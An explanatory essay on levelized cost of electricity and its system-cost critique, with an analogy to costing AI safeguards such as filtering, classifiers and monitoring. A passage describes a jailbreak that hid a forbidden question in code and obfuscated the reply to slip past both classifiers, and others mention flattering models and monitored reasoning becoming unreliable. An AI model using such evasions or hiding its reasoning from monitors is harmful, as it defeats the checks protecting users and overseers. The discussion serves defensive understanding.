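# Levelized cost of electricity, its system-cost critique, and the costing of AI safeguards

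## Power plants, AI safeguards and the question that links them

Levelized cost of electricity (LCOE), the usual measure of what power from a given kind of plant costs, is a plant's discounted lifetime cost divided by its discounted lifetime output, in dollars per megawatt-hour. Discounting gives less weight to money and power in later years than to money and power today. Investors, officials and journalists use LCOE to rank wind and solar farms against coal, gas and nuclear plants. The MIT economist Joskow (2010), in *Comparing the Costs of Intermittent and Dispatchable Electricity Generating Technologies*, called that use a mistake because the figure doesn't account for when a plant produces power. Other economists have added that LCOE leaves out what the rest of the grid must do to accommodate the plant.

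AI developers have begun to quote a similar kind of number for safeguards, which are measures meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting harm. They often report the extra computing a safeguard requires as a single percentage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says one recent set of filters requires about 1 percent more computing. Does the objection to LCOE also apply to figures like this?

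### Electricity by the hour

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity. A plant running at one megawatt for one hour delivers one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. A 100 MW plant running at full capacity produces 2,400 MWh in a day and 876,000 MWh in a year, according to *How much electricity does a power plant generate?* from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office.

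Few plants come close to running at full power all year. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of what it would produce if it did. According to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, plants that run almost continuously, such as nuclear plants, have capacity factors of 70 percent or more. "Peaking" plants, which operators start up for a few hours on a hot afternoon, tend to stay below 15 percent.

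Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment because a mismatch changes the grid's frequency. Britain's grid carries alternating current, which reverses direction and back 50 times a second. That frequency falls when people draw more power than plants supply, and rises when plants supply too much. Appliances tolerate only a narrow range. *What is frequency?*, a guide from the British grid operator, NESO, gives the legal limit as 0.5 hertz either side of 50, and NESO aims to stay within 0.2. Its control room asks plants to raise or lower their output throughout the day, and its fastest emergency service responds within half a second.

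So electricity generated at noon cannot be used at seven in the evening unless somebody has paid for a battery or a reservoir to store it. In 2010, Joskow could treat storage as uneconomic for most uses, but that has started to change. The International Energy Agency's mid-2026 review, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, found Australian wholesale prices about 45 percent lower than a year before and attributed part of the drop to growing battery capacity. Most grids still have far less storage than they could use.

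As a result, the wholesale price, at which generators sell in bulk, changes from hour to hour. Grid operators first use the plants that cost least to run for one more megawatt-hour, then add costlier ones until supply meets demand. The costliest plant in use typically sets the price for everyone. At midday, solar panels, which burn no fuel, meet much of the demand and the price falls. After sunset, gas plants take over and the price rises. *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026), from ACER, the EU agency of energy regulators, found that the average gap between a day's lowest and highest hourly prices was about five times as large in 2025 as in 2020.

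In France in spring 2026, the average price of electricity was a poor guide to what a megawatt-hour was worth at any particular hour. pv magazine's *Negative electricity prices in France hit a new record* (2026) reported an average price of around €40 per megawatt-hour, but an average of €111 in the morning and evening hours. The typical gap between a day's low and its high was €143. In early May the price fell to minus €498, just above the lowest that regulators allow.

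A price below zero means generators pay others to take their power. Prices go negative when the system lacks flexibility, because some plants cannot shut down quickly or have contracts that give them no reason to. The IEA counted negative prices in about a fifth of hours in California and South Australia in the first half of 2026. In Sweden and Finland, where both suppliers and consumers had become more flexible, the share fell from around 6 percent to 2 percent.

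How a plant can respond depends on its type. Operators can turn a dispatchable source, such as gas or hydro, up or down when they choose. The output of a variable source, such as wind or solar, follows the weather; Joskow and many others call these sources "intermittent". Operators can reduce a wind farm's output, but they can't raise it above what the wind allows. Toulouse School of Economics' *In search of a level playing field for electricity costs* (2018) notes that one more unit of solar power costs nothing to produce while the sun shines, but the same panel can't produce it at night at any price.

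### The kinds of AI safeguard, and who pays for them

Large AI models pick up dangerous knowledge from the vast collections of text they are trained on. Developers can intervene at several points, from selecting that text to reviewing records of conversations long after release.

Developers can begin by filtering harmful material out of the training data. A model that has not read the relevant virology papers should be less useful to somebody planning an outbreak. The developer pays for the filtering before the model has any users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research on AI risks, lists that expense among the obstacles, along with filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset. Legitimate users are affected too, since a vaccine researcher loses access to the same knowledge as an attacker. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025),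 an interim volume in the same series, gives the example of coding, a skill that makes a model valuable to legitimate programmers but also helps with cyberattacks.

Safety training changes how the model behaves. In the most common form, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answer they rate highly. In adversarial training, developers write their own "jailbreaks", which are prompts meant to get around the model's restrictions, and train the model to refuse them. The obvious expenses are raters' wages and computing. The work is never quite finished, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones. Training can also have side effects for users. A model trained on raters' approval sometimes flatters the user, for example by praising a haiku that has the wrong number of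 syllables.

A third family of methods changes a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers that form inside it as it processes text and that correspond loosely to the ideas in that text. "Unlearning" algorithms, for instance, retrain the model to suppress what it knows about a dangerous subject. Because the change is made to the model itself, it adds nothing to the cost of each answer. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current algorithms can damage the model's other abilities and that the suppression does not always hold.

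A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that sorts text into harmful and harmless. It reads the user's request, the model's reply or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The developer pays for the computing this takes on every message and may pass the cost on in its prices. Classifiers also make mistakes. When one blocks a harmless request, which is called a false refusal, the user doesn't get an answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's classifiers made its models more expensive to use and more likely to refuse harmless questions.

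The last safeguard is review after the fact. Staff and automated monitors search usage records for signs of abuse and close accounts. The developer pays for the reviewers, and safety researchers can lose access when their tests look like attacks. Review that finds abuse a week later can stop the next attempt, but it cannot undo what the user did with the answer.

The safety tax is everything that people give up to make an AI system safer, including money, speed and capability. Overhead usually refers to just one part of it, the extra computing that a safeguard needs, as a percentage of the computing used without it. Data filtering and unlearning can have zero overhead in daily use and still carry a substantial safety tax.

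### Several imperfect layers

None of these measures is reliable alone. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, skilled attackers given ten tries still got past leading models' safeguards about half the time using prompt injection (feeding the model text that contains hostile instructions). One public contest collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

Developers have responded with defence in depth, which combines several imperfect layers of protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares this to public health, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together greatly reduce infections. It also illustrates the layers as slices of Swiss cheese in a row, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. Bengio and colleagues count four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after release, and society's capacity to absorb harm. Some layers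 don't involve the model. Controls on the sale of laboratory reagents would hinder a would-be poisoner regardless of what a chatbot had told him, and their cost would fall largely on suppliers and laboratories rather than on any AI company.

The benefit of adding a second safeguard depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose each of two filters misses one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through and the second filter adds no protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* specifies *independent* layers in its definition. The cheese diagram cannot show whether the layers that developers actually build are independent, so this has to be tested.

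### Three parts of one objection

LCOE measures a plant's cost as if the plant stood alone, and a figure such as "1 percent extra compute" treats a safeguard the same way. Anthropic gives that figure for its second generation of classifiers, while *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 23.7 percent for the first. The drop is real engineering progress, but it does not follow that a developer could add up such percentages across safeguards to get the cost of being safe, or rank safeguards by them and buy the cheapest.

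Critics of LCOE object to how it is used, not to the calculation itself. Toulouse School of Economics still recommends it for comparing technologies that produce at the same times, such as two types of solar panel. By the same reasoning, overhead should be a fair way to choose between two classifiers that do the same job on the same model. Problems arise when the options do different jobs or depend on one another, and critics of LCOE have made three separate points about such comparisons.

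Units of output differ in value. LCOE counts every megawatt-hour equally, although in France an evening one may sell for €111 and a midday one for a negative price. For safeguards, even the right unit is unclear. A percentage of computing measures input. If the output is blocked attacks, some blocks matter far more than others. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work across many dangerous questions. Blocked attacks also have no market price to reflect these differences, as electricity does for each hour.

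Elements also affect one another. As solar output has grown in Europe, gas plants have had to stop and start more often. ACER counted an average of 57 start-ups a day in 2019 and 88 in 2025, while the running time per start fell from 69 hours to 38. Each start costs the gas plant money, which a solar farm's LCOE does not include. Safeguards interact in comparable ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap classifier that reads everything and sends only about a tenth of the traffic to an expensive one, so the cost of running the expensive one depends on how much the cheap one passes on. Interactions can also do harm. Some developers monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and if they also train the model to score well with the monitor, the written reasoning can become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

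Elements of a system can also fail together. A calm spell can cover half a continent, and a second wind farm is little help when the air is still over both. According to ACER, wind in the EU and Norway produced less than a tenth of its capacity for 16.6 percent of the winter season in 2025, up from 10.3 percent in 2020. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar problem in Anthropic's first-generation system, which had one classifier for requests and another for replies. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through computer code, then tell the model to reassemble it and to answer with brackets between the letters. The request looked like ordinary code and the reply looked like gibberish, so a single trick got past both classifiers. In one respect this is worse than the weather, because attackers deliberately look for gaps that two safeguards share, while calm spells are not timed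 to hit the grid at its weakest.

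## How levelized cost is calculated and how it became the headline figure for clean energy

A levelized cost is the flat price at which a power plant would exactly pay for itself. Imagine that the owner sells every megawatt-hour at one price for the plant's whole life. If that price is too low, lenders and shareholders never get the return they asked for. If it is too high, they get more than they asked for. LCOE is the price in between:

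$$\text{LCOE} = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{n} C_t/(1+r)^t}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} E_t/(1+r)^t}$$

*C* is everything the owner spends in year *t*, including construction, upkeep and fuel. *E* is the electricity the plant produces in that year, and *n* is the plant's last year of operation. The discount rate, *r*, is the yearly return that investors require. At a rate of 7.7 percent, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 48 cents today.

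The levelized cost formula discounts future electricity output because it is discounting the revenue from that output, even though a megawatt-hour in 2040 will supply as much energy as one today. Revenue in each year is price times output. Because the formula holds the price constant, the price can be factored out of the sum, which leaves discounted output in the denominator.

### A wind farm, worked through

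The investment bank Lazard publishes the best-known set of these figures. Its *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (July 2026) includes a worked example of an American wind farm on a very good site. The farm has a capacity of 300 MW and a capacity factor of 55 percent, so it produces 300 MW × 0.55 × 8,760 hours, or about 1.445 million MWh a year. It costs $1,900 per kilowatt to build, or $570 million in total. Upkeep starts at about $7.4 million a year, there is no fuel to buy, and the farm lasts 30 years.

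Lenders supply 60 percent of the $570 million at 8 percent interest, and shareholders supply the other 40 percent and expect a 12 percent return. The owner can deduct interest from taxable profit, which at Lazard's 40 percent tax rate lowers the after-tax cost of borrowing to 4.8 percent. The average of 4.8 and 12 percent, weighted by the shares of debt and equity, is 7.7 percent.

When output is the same every year, there is a shortcut. Treat the construction cost as a mortgage and find the level yearly payment that clears it:

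$$\text{yearly payment} = \text{capital} \times \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

At 7.7 percent over 30 years, the fraction is 0.0863, so the annual payment is $49.2 million. Upkeep brings the total to $56.6 million a year, and dividing that by 1.445 million MWh gives about $39 per MWh.

Lazard's answer is $36.7. It tries a price, works out the cash left for shareholders each year after upkeep, debt payments and tax, and adjusts the price until they earn 12 percent. Two of the differences from the shortcut nearly cancel out. Lazard lets upkeep grow by 2.25 percent a year, roughly the pace of inflation, which adds about $1.30 to the price. It also assumes each year's money arrives in the middle of the year instead of at the end, which takes off nearly as much.

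The rest of the gap comes from tax and debt. The owner in Lazard's model deducts the cost of the turbines over five years, although they last for thirty, and immediately turns the resulting paper losses into cash. The 40 percent tax on profits, which would normally raise the price, instead brings the owner $38.5 million in the first year and $65.9 million in the second. Shareholders recover their $228 million during the fifth year, while the lenders, who charge less, are not fully repaid until the thirtieth. Because cheaper debt provides most of the farm's financing for most of its life, the shortcut's 7.7 percent rate is too high. On Lazard's inputs, the project as a whole earns about 6 percent after tax.

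Spreading the same deductions evenly over thirty years would raise the result to about $52. Lazard labels the example "unsubsidized" because it leaves out the tax credits for wind, but a fast write-off is a tax advantage too. Power Magazine's *The Economic Thicket of Generating Cost Comparisons* describes a 2016 US National Academies report that likewise criticized official US estimates for giving wind and solar faster write-offs than other technologies could get.

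The owner in the example receives the same $36.7 in year 30 as in year 1, although prices in general will have roughly doubled by then. If the price instead rose by 2.25 percent a year, as upkeep does, it could start at about $31 and give investors the same return. British and Australian agencies publish their figures in constant prices, so comparing them with Lazard's requires accounting for inflation as well as converting the currency.

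### What the discount rate does

Lazard applies a rate of 7.7 percent to every kind of plant and then shows how the averages change at other rates. The figures below are for new plants, in dollars per MWh. A combined-cycle plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the waste heat to drive a second.

| New plant | Range in 2026 (at 7.7%) | Average at 4.2% | Average at 7.7% | Average at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
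| Onshore wind | 37–99 | 53 | 68 | 81 |
| Solar farm | 40–98 | 53 | 69 | 83 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 51–129 | 74 | 90 | 105 |
| Coal | 72–177 | 89 | 125 | 157 |
| Offshore wind | 105–167 | 105 | 136 | 163 |
| Gas peaking | 144–276 | 160 | 210 | 252 |
| Nuclear | 175–255 | 130 | 215 | 291 |

Raising the discount rate from 4.2 to 10 percent more than doubles the cost of nuclear power but adds only about two fifths to the cost of combined-cycle gas. The difference comes from the delay between spending money and selling power. Lazard assumes that a nuclear plant takes seven years to build and then runs for 60 to 80. Capital accounts for $147 of its lowest figure for nuclear, $175. At 4.2 percent, a dollar earned 60 years from now is worth about eight cents today, and at 7.7 percent it is worth about one cent. For combined-cycle gas, capital is only about half of the lowest figure, and fuel is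 most of the rest. The discount rate barely affects the fuel cost because the owner pays for fuel in the same year the power is sold.

Solar stays cheaper than combined-cycle gas whatever the rate, with an average cost $21 lower at 4.2 percent and $22 lower at 10 percent. The rate matters much more for nuclear power, which is cheaper than a gas peaking plant at the lowest rate and considerably more expensive at the highest. Someone who wants to make nuclear power look affordable or hopelessly expensive can largely do so by choosing the rate.

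The right discount rate isn't obvious. Using one rate for every technology treats a reactor that may open years late as no riskier than a solar farm that takes a year to build, and Lazard itself notes that the cost of capital depends on the risks of each kind of plant. The British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Electricity Generation Costs 2025* (2026) instead uses a separate "hurdle rate", the lowest return at which a developer would go ahead, for each technology. This is more realistic, but it includes a judgement about risk in a number that readers take for an engineering fact.

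### Flattering capacity factors

The capacity factor can matter as much as the discount rate. If Lazard's wind farm were on a site with a capacity factor of 30 percent instead of 55, its yearly costs would be the same but its output would fall by nearly half, raising the levelized cost from $37 to $67. Lazard uses 30 percent, along with more expensive turbines and upkeep, for the high end of its wind cost range.

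An advocate who wants a lower number can therefore assume a windier site or a more reliable reactor. Joskow complained that proponents of every technology, conventional or renewable, did this for political and public-relations purposes. He cited work by the economist Boccard, who found that wind farms produced less electricity than forecast.

The same trick can make a competitor look more expensive. Lazard assumes that a combined-cycle gas plant runs at 90 percent of its capacity for its lowest cost figure and 30 percent for its highest. The choice between these assumptions heavily affects any comparison of wind with gas, and British ministers used 30 percent in theirs.

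### From regulated utilities to Lazard

American utilities used levelized cost for decades before anybody applied it to wind. They were local monopolies whose regulators set prices to cover costs plus a permitted return. A utility that wanted to build a plant had to justify the choice to its regulator, and Joskow describes levelized cost as a "rule of thumb" that developed to meet this need. The regulator's accounting rules already determined how customers would be charged for a plant's capital cost over the years. The utility added expected running costs, discounted the whole stream to the present, converted it into a constant yearly sum and divided that by yearly output. It was then supposed to build the plant with the lowest levelized cost.

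The method suited utilities choosing among coal, nuclear and combined-cycle gas plants. These plants would all run through most hours of the year, so a megawatt-hour from one was worth about as much as a megawatt-hour from another. Utilities also had no wholesale market in which to price the power.

Companies that sell into a market instead forecast prices and sales, estimate each year's profit, and build a plant if the discounted value of those profits exceeds the cost of construction. But levelized cost remained in use after the system that produced it had ended. Joskow found that by 2010 it was the most widely used way of comparing wind and solar with other power sources. The US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory offered an online calculator for it. Some utilities bought renewable power by taking the lowest offers per megawatt-hour, regardless of when the power would be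 delivered. EIA forecast that by 2020 wind would have a lower levelized cost than coal or nuclear.

Advocates began to talk of "grid parity", the point at which wind or solar costs no more than conventional power. Besides his objection about timing, Joskow argued that a technology that really cost less wouldn't need subsidies and mandates. His example was an offshore wind farm in New England whose contract price was 18.7 cents per kilowatt-hour ($187 per MWh), rising by 3.5 percent a year. That was about three times the region's wholesale price in 2009.

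Lazard began its annual report in 2007, and its published record of averages starts in 2009. That year it put solar farms at $359 per MWh, wind at $135 and combined-cycle gas at $83. Wind fell below gas in 2011, and solar did so in 2015, by $1. By 2021 solar had reached $36, a tenth of its 2009 cost, while gas had fallen only to $60.

Costs have since risen for every technology. Solar stands at $69 in the 2026 report, 18 percent more than in 2025 and nearly twice the 2021 low, though still 81 percent below 2009. Lazard blames higher capital costs, interest rates, tariffs and supply chains. Combined-cycle gas has risen to $90, which Lazard (2026) called a 15-year high, partly because turbines are in short supply. Renewables have kept their cost advantage even as they have become more expensive.

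### "Cheaper than gas"

By early 2019, when Democrats in Congress proposed a Green New Deal, levelized cost had become part of ordinary political argument. Power Magazine lists the official US estimates at the time: $37 for onshore wind, $46.5 for solar and $48.3 for combined-cycle gas. Lazard was reporting that in some scenarios new wind and solar cost no more than running an existing conventional plant. The Berkeley economist Severin Borenstein told the magazine that the metric is "useful as a starting point, but is widely abused". He compared the misuse to noticing that bicycles cost less than cars and concluding that everybody should buy a bicycle.

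The 2025 edition came out while President Trump and Republicans in Congress were trying to abolish the tax credits for wind and solar. Scientific American's *Wind and Solar Energy Are Cheaper Than Electricity from Fossil-Fuel Plants* led with the finding that renewables could compete without subsidies. Supporters of the credits could use that as proof that the country had backed the right technologies, while opponents could answer, as Joskow had fifteen years earlier, that technologies this cheap don't need help. Congress later moved up the deadlines for projects to qualify, Utility Dive reported. In Lazard's 2026 report, the most generous credit cuts the lowest levelized cost for solar from $40 to $16, and for wind from $37 to $11.

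Scientific American's headline also omitted that Lazard's claim is about new plants. Lazard's 2025 report put new onshore wind at $37 to $86 per MWh, a new combined-cycle gas plant at $48 to $109, and an existing gas plant, whose owner has already paid to build it, at $24 to $39. The article gives these figures further down and calls them an important caveat. It also inverts the definition of levelized cost, describing it as lifetime energy divided by cost.

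British politicians have argued over this point. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, told his Conservative opposite number, Claire Coutinho, that her comparison was "absolute nonsense". He objected that she was comparing the cost of building and running renewables with the cost of only running gas plants (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025). Which comparison is fair depends on the decision. If a country needs more capacity, it has to pay for new plants of some kind, so the comparison should include the cost of building each option. If its old gas plants can keep running for another decade, new renewables should be compared with the cost of running those plants.

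On 14 January 2026 the government announced contracts for 8.4 gigawatts of offshore wind at an average of £90.91 per MWh. Its press release, *Record breaking auction for offshore wind secured*, compared this price with a levelized cost of £147 per MWh for a new gas plant and called wind 40 percent cheaper. In the Commons, the Labour MP Jeevun Sandher shortened this to "wind power 40% cheaper than natural gas", omitting the reference to a new plant (Parallel Parliament, *Offshore Wind*, 2026).

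The notes to the press release also state that the £147 assumes the gas plant runs at 30 percent of its capacity. Lempriere (2026), in *New UK onshore wind and solar is '50% cheaper' than new gas*, points out that this matches Britain's existing gas plants. But those plants run so little partly because wind and solar have taken many of their hours. As more wind farms open, a gas plant spreads its construction cost over less output and its levelized cost rises, so wind looks cheaper by comparison even if its own cost has not fallen. NESO's *FOI 26 058 levelised cost electricity CCGT plants* (2026), a reply to a question from the public about these assumptions, points to published figures for the same kind of plant running at 10, 50 and 90 percent of capacity.

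The other qualification is that the £91 is the price developers accepted for a government contract, not a levelized cost. The government's levelized estimate for offshore wind, in the same notes, is £103. Comparing levelized costs would have made wind 30 percent cheaper than gas instead of 40. Using the contract price doesn't always favour the government. For the second part of the auction, the official table in *New auction delivers unprecedented clean homegrown power* gives onshore wind a contract price of £72 and a levelized cost of £58.

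According to the consultancy SEC Newgate's *AR7*, the Conservative Coutinho argued that the wind figure excluded the "extra costs of grid, backup, and wasted wind" while the gas figure included a carbon tax. In the Commons, the MP replying for her party demanded a "full systems cost" instead and, according to Parallel Parliament, complained that Miliband had cancelled an official attempt to produce one. Coutinho's objection to the wind figure matches economists' criticism of LCOE. Her objection to the gas figure is weaker, because a carbon tax is a real expense for the plant's owner, and leaving it out would treat the damage from emissions as free.

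Carbon Brief's *What UK's record auction for offshore wind means for bills* cites analysis that the offshore contracts would be roughly "cost neutral" for consumers, because lower wholesale prices would offset payments to the wind farms. On that analysis, electricity bills would change much less than the 40 percent difference between £91 and £147 might suggest.

Australia's argument centres on GenCost, an annual report from the national science agency, CSIRO, and the country's electricity market operator. Renewable energy companies cite it to argue against coal, and the conservative Coalition has disputed its methods. In July 2025 the Coalition asked why CSIRO would not publish the modelling behind its renewables figures (Johnson, 2025, *CSIRO won't release GenCost renewables modelling*). The next edition came with an open-source model. Graham, Hayward and Foster (2026) say in *GenCost 2025-26*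 that stakeholders had asked for more transparency for several years. Stakeholders had also asked for the cost of a whole electricity system, which the new edition includes alongside the usual levelized costs.

The extra figure did not end the argument, since people could now choose between two kinds of number. When the draft appeared in December 2025, the head of the Clean Energy Council, which represents the renewables industry, praised it for judging whole systems and not "individual technologies in isolation". In her next sentence, quoted in pv magazine's *Renewables still Australia's lowest-cost option, says CSIRO* (2025), she said that power from a new coal plant would cost at least twice as much as solar and wind. The lawyers Danne, Groom and Trute (2026) took a more cautious view in *GenCost 2025-26*, writing that the draft confirmed that solar and onshore wind were the cheapest way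 to supply renewable electricity, but not *reliable* renewable electricity.

The cost ranges for 2050 overlap in the final report of July 2026. A system built mostly on solar and wind would cost 141 to 152 Australian dollars per MWh, including storage, backup and transmission, while power from new coal plants would cost 107 to 182. The press release, CSIRO's *GenCost 2025-26* (2026), therefore calls renewables the lowest-cost pathway to net zero emissions, but says new coal could be competitive on cost alone. It objects to coal because the country would have to make more expensive emissions cuts elsewhere.

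### What the publishers say about their own number

Lazard acknowledges that its figures exclude the costs of power line congestion, network upgrades, most permitting, and wind output that is wasted when the grid cannot take it. Samuel Scroggins, who heads its renewables group, told pv magazine in *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, says Lazard* that transmission and land costs vary too much from place to place to include. He added that wind needs more land than solar, so it could be the more expensive of the two in some places.

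Other omissions favour fossil fuels and nuclear power. Lazard's main figures put no price on air pollution, greenhouse gases or the long-term consequences of nuclear power. When Lazard adds a carbon price of $20 to $60 a ton as a test, the range for combined-cycle gas rises from $51–$129 to $59–$152. A fuller account therefore need not count against wind and solar. Since critics pressed the point, Lazard has also published a separate estimate of the cost of backing up wind and solar with reliable capacity.

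Lazard describes LCOE as a benchmark rather than a planning tool. Graham and his colleagues call it "a simple screening tool" and note that Australia's national grid plan doesn't use it. The British energy department's power-system models use the construction and running costs behind levelized costs, but not the levelized costs themselves. The department still publishes LCOE because it finds the figure effective for communication, so a government can defend its grid plan in public with different calculations from those it used to make the plan.

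There is still a good case for using levelized cost to compare plants of the same type. When Lazard compares solar farms in 2009 with solar farms in 2021, most of the usual objections don't apply because the plants all produce power in the same daylight hours. The fall from $359 to $36 reflected a real drop in the cost of building and running a solar farm. That drop would have been harder to see in a study of a whole grid, where fuel prices, demand and the other plants also change.

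Later work that counted revenue as well as cost supports the same conclusion. Glenk and Reichelstein (2021), in *Intermittent versus Dispatchable Power Sources*, measured profit margins in the California and Texas power markets. They found that solar and wind became substantially more competitive between 2012 and 2019, mainly because their lifetime costs fell. In California, solar farms showed the first signs of driving down the price of their own power, but the gains far outweighed this effect. Someone tracking only levelized cost over those years would have been right about the direction of change.

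The fuller alternatives are also hard to use. Graham and colleagues noticed that the public was still very interested in Australia's future mix of power plants, but published system modelling had not grown. They suspected that commercial models were too complex and expensive, so they made their own as short and fast as they could. It still needs specialised software, and they expect people with a university-level education to have the most success with it. By contrast, a journalist can check the levelized cost of Lazard's wind farm to within a few dollars on a pocket calculator.

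## Why two plants with the same levelized cost can differ in worth

In a 2011 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Joskow objected that ranking plants by levelized cost treats every megawatt-hour as one product with one price. But the price of electricity depends on the hour, so comparing costs alone doesn't work as well as it does for many goods, such as wheat, where a miller doesn't care which farm a ton came from. Joskow estimated that the highest and lowest hourly prices in a typical year can differ by up to four orders of magnitude, once payments to plants for being available at critical times are included.

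Fuel prices vary much less than electricity prices because people can store fuel. *Why wind is not coal* (Hirth, Ueckerdt and Edenhofer, 2015) compares German prices in 2012. The range between the highest and lowest electricity price was about ten times the average price, compared with 70 percent of the average for natural gas and 36 percent for crude oil. The paper concludes that a wind farm and a coal plant produce different economic goods, even though nobody can tell their electricity apart at any given moment. Comparing their levelized costs therefore means comparing the costs of producing two different goods.

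### Joskow's example

Joskow imagined a year in which power sells for $90 per MWh during 3,000 peak hours and $40 during 5,760 off-peak hours. An investor can add one megawatt of either of two plants, and one megawatt is too little to affect the price.

The dispatchable plant resembles a nuclear reactor. Construction and fixed upkeep cost $300,000 a year, and each megawatt-hour costs another $20 to produce. Because $20 is below both prices, the plant runs whenever it can. Maintenance takes a tenth of the year, all of it off-peak, so the plant produces 7,884 MWh. The total cost is $300,000 + 7,884 × $20 = $457,680, or $58.1 per MWh.

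The variable plant resembles a wind farm. It costs $150,000 a year, has no running costs and produces 2,628 MWh, a capacity factor of 30 percent. Its levelized cost is $57.1, a dollar less than its rival's. Whether it makes money depends on when those 2,628 MWh arrive:

| Plant | Peak MWh | Off-peak MWh | Revenue | Cost | Profit | Revenue per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchable | 3,000 | 4,884 | $465,360 | $457,680 | $7,680 | $59.0 |
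| Variable, all off-peak | 0 | 2,628 | $105,120 | $150,000 | −$44,880 | $40.0 |
| Variable, 500 hours at peak | 500 | 2,128 | $130,120 | $150,000 | −$19,880 | $49.5 |
| Variable, all at peak | 2,628 | 0 | $236,520 | $150,000 | $86,520 | $90.0 |

The all-off-peak case is extreme, though Joskow thought it not wildly different from wind in California, which blew mostly at night. The case with 500 peak hours is more typical. In that case the plant produces at 17 percent of its capacity during peak hours, and New York's wind farms produced at between 14 and 23 percent on summer afternoons from 2007 to 2009. The last case is closer to a solar plant in a place where demand peaks while the sun shines.

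To break even, the variable plant needs to sell about 898 of its 2,628 MWh, or 34 percent, at the peak price. Peak hours also make up 34 percent of the year, so the plant's levelized cost is a good guide to its profit only if the wind blows as much in peak hours as in the rest of the year.

A utility that buys at the lowest price per megawatt-hour can't distinguish between the three variable plants, since they all cost $57. Joskow proposed that developers sell their power at market prices and bid for the subsidy they would need on top. In his example, the developer of the off-peak plant would need about $17 per MWh and the developer of the 500-hour plant about $7.60, while the developer of the all-peak plant would need nothing. He also criticised the federal tax credit for wind because it paid 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour at any time of day.

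The example leaves out carbon emissions and integration costs, which are the extra costs a source causes in the rest of the power system. If the price of power doesn't include the damage from burning coal and gas, market revenue understates a wind farm's worth to society. Counting that damage doesn't necessarily favour the wind farm over its rival. Joskow pointed out that if the dispatchable plant is a nuclear reactor, a carbon price would make it more attractive, because each megawatt of nuclear capacity produces three times as much electricity as a megawatt of wind and so displaces more fossil fuel.

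### An expensive plant that rarely runs

Levelized cost can also make a useful plant look bad. Gas peaking plants average $210 per MWh, near the bottom of Lazard's table. Joskow argued that a gas turbine with a levelized cost of $250 per MWh is not necessarily expensive if it runs reliably whenever the market price is higher. Wind power at $60 isn't cheap if most of it arrives at night, when power is worth $25.

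Cost figures for central Europe from Hirth and colleagues show why. A simple gas turbine costs €60,000 per megawatt each year in fixed costs, plus €140 for each megawatt-hour it produces. A combined-cycle gas plant costs €100,000 and €55, and a nuclear plant €400,000 and €10. Suppose a grid needs one more megawatt for only the 200 hours of highest demand. With the fixed cost spread over 200 MWh, each MWh costs €440 from the simple turbine, €555 from the combined-cycle plant and €2,010 from the nuclear plant. If the grid needed that megawatt for 90 percent of the year, each MWh would cost about €148 from the simple turbine and €61 from the nuclear plant.

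With these figures, the simple turbine is cheaper than the combined-cycle plant if it runs for less than about 470 hours a year. Its levelized cost is high mostly because it runs so little. Hirth and colleagues call the error of judging it by that number alone "base load bias", because it favours plants that run around the clock over plants that run only at peak times. The critique of levelized cost therefore applies to more than wind and solar, and a similar mistake is possible with an AI safeguard that acts rarely.

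### Why a source loses value as it grows

Joskow's investor adds a single megawatt, which is too little to change prices, but a country that builds thousands of megawatts of solar panels lowers them. Suppose investors build so many copies of the profitable all-peak plant that the price in its 2,628 hours falls from $90 to $57. The original plant's profit disappears, although its cost and output haven't changed. The dispatchable plant also gets $57 in those hours, but they account for only a third of its output.

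On windy days, wind farms keep the most expensive plants switched off, which lowers the price of electricity when wind farms sell most of their power. Solar farms have the same effect at midday. Economists call this the "merit-order effect", or sometimes "cannibalization".

Hirth (2013), in *The Market Value of Variable Renewables*, measured the result with a "value factor". This is the average price a source earns, divided by the average price over all hours:

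$$\text{value factor} = \frac{\sum_h p_h g_h \,/\, \sum_h g_h}{\sum_h p_h \,/\, H}$$

Here *p* is the price in hour *h*, *g* is the source's output in that hour, and *H* is the number of hours. A plant with constant output has a value factor of 100 percent. In Joskow's example the average price is $57.1, so the variable plant's value factor is 70 percent when all its output is off-peak, 87 percent with 500 peak hours, and 158 percent when all its output is at peak.

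A source's value factor can start above 100 percent if it tends to produce when demand is high. German solar farms earned an average of €56 per MWh in 2011, when the average price was €51. As the source grows, the merit-order effect lowers its value factor. Hirth combined earlier studies, market data and a model of the European power system, and estimated that wind's value factor falls from 110 percent to between 50 and 80 percent as wind grows from nothing to 30 percent of electricity consumption. Solar's value factor falls that low at a share of only 15 percent, because its output is concentrated in fewer hours. In a separate study, Hirth found that solar's value in Germany had fallen from 133 percent of the average price to 98 percent by the time its share reached 4.7 percent.

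The range for wind is wide partly because the decline depends on the rest of the system. Hydro plants with reservoirs soften it by holding back water on windy days and selling power on calm ones. The decline also eases over time, as owners close old plants and build ones that suit the new pattern of prices. It is therefore steeper in models that keep the existing mix of plants fixed than in models that allow these changes.

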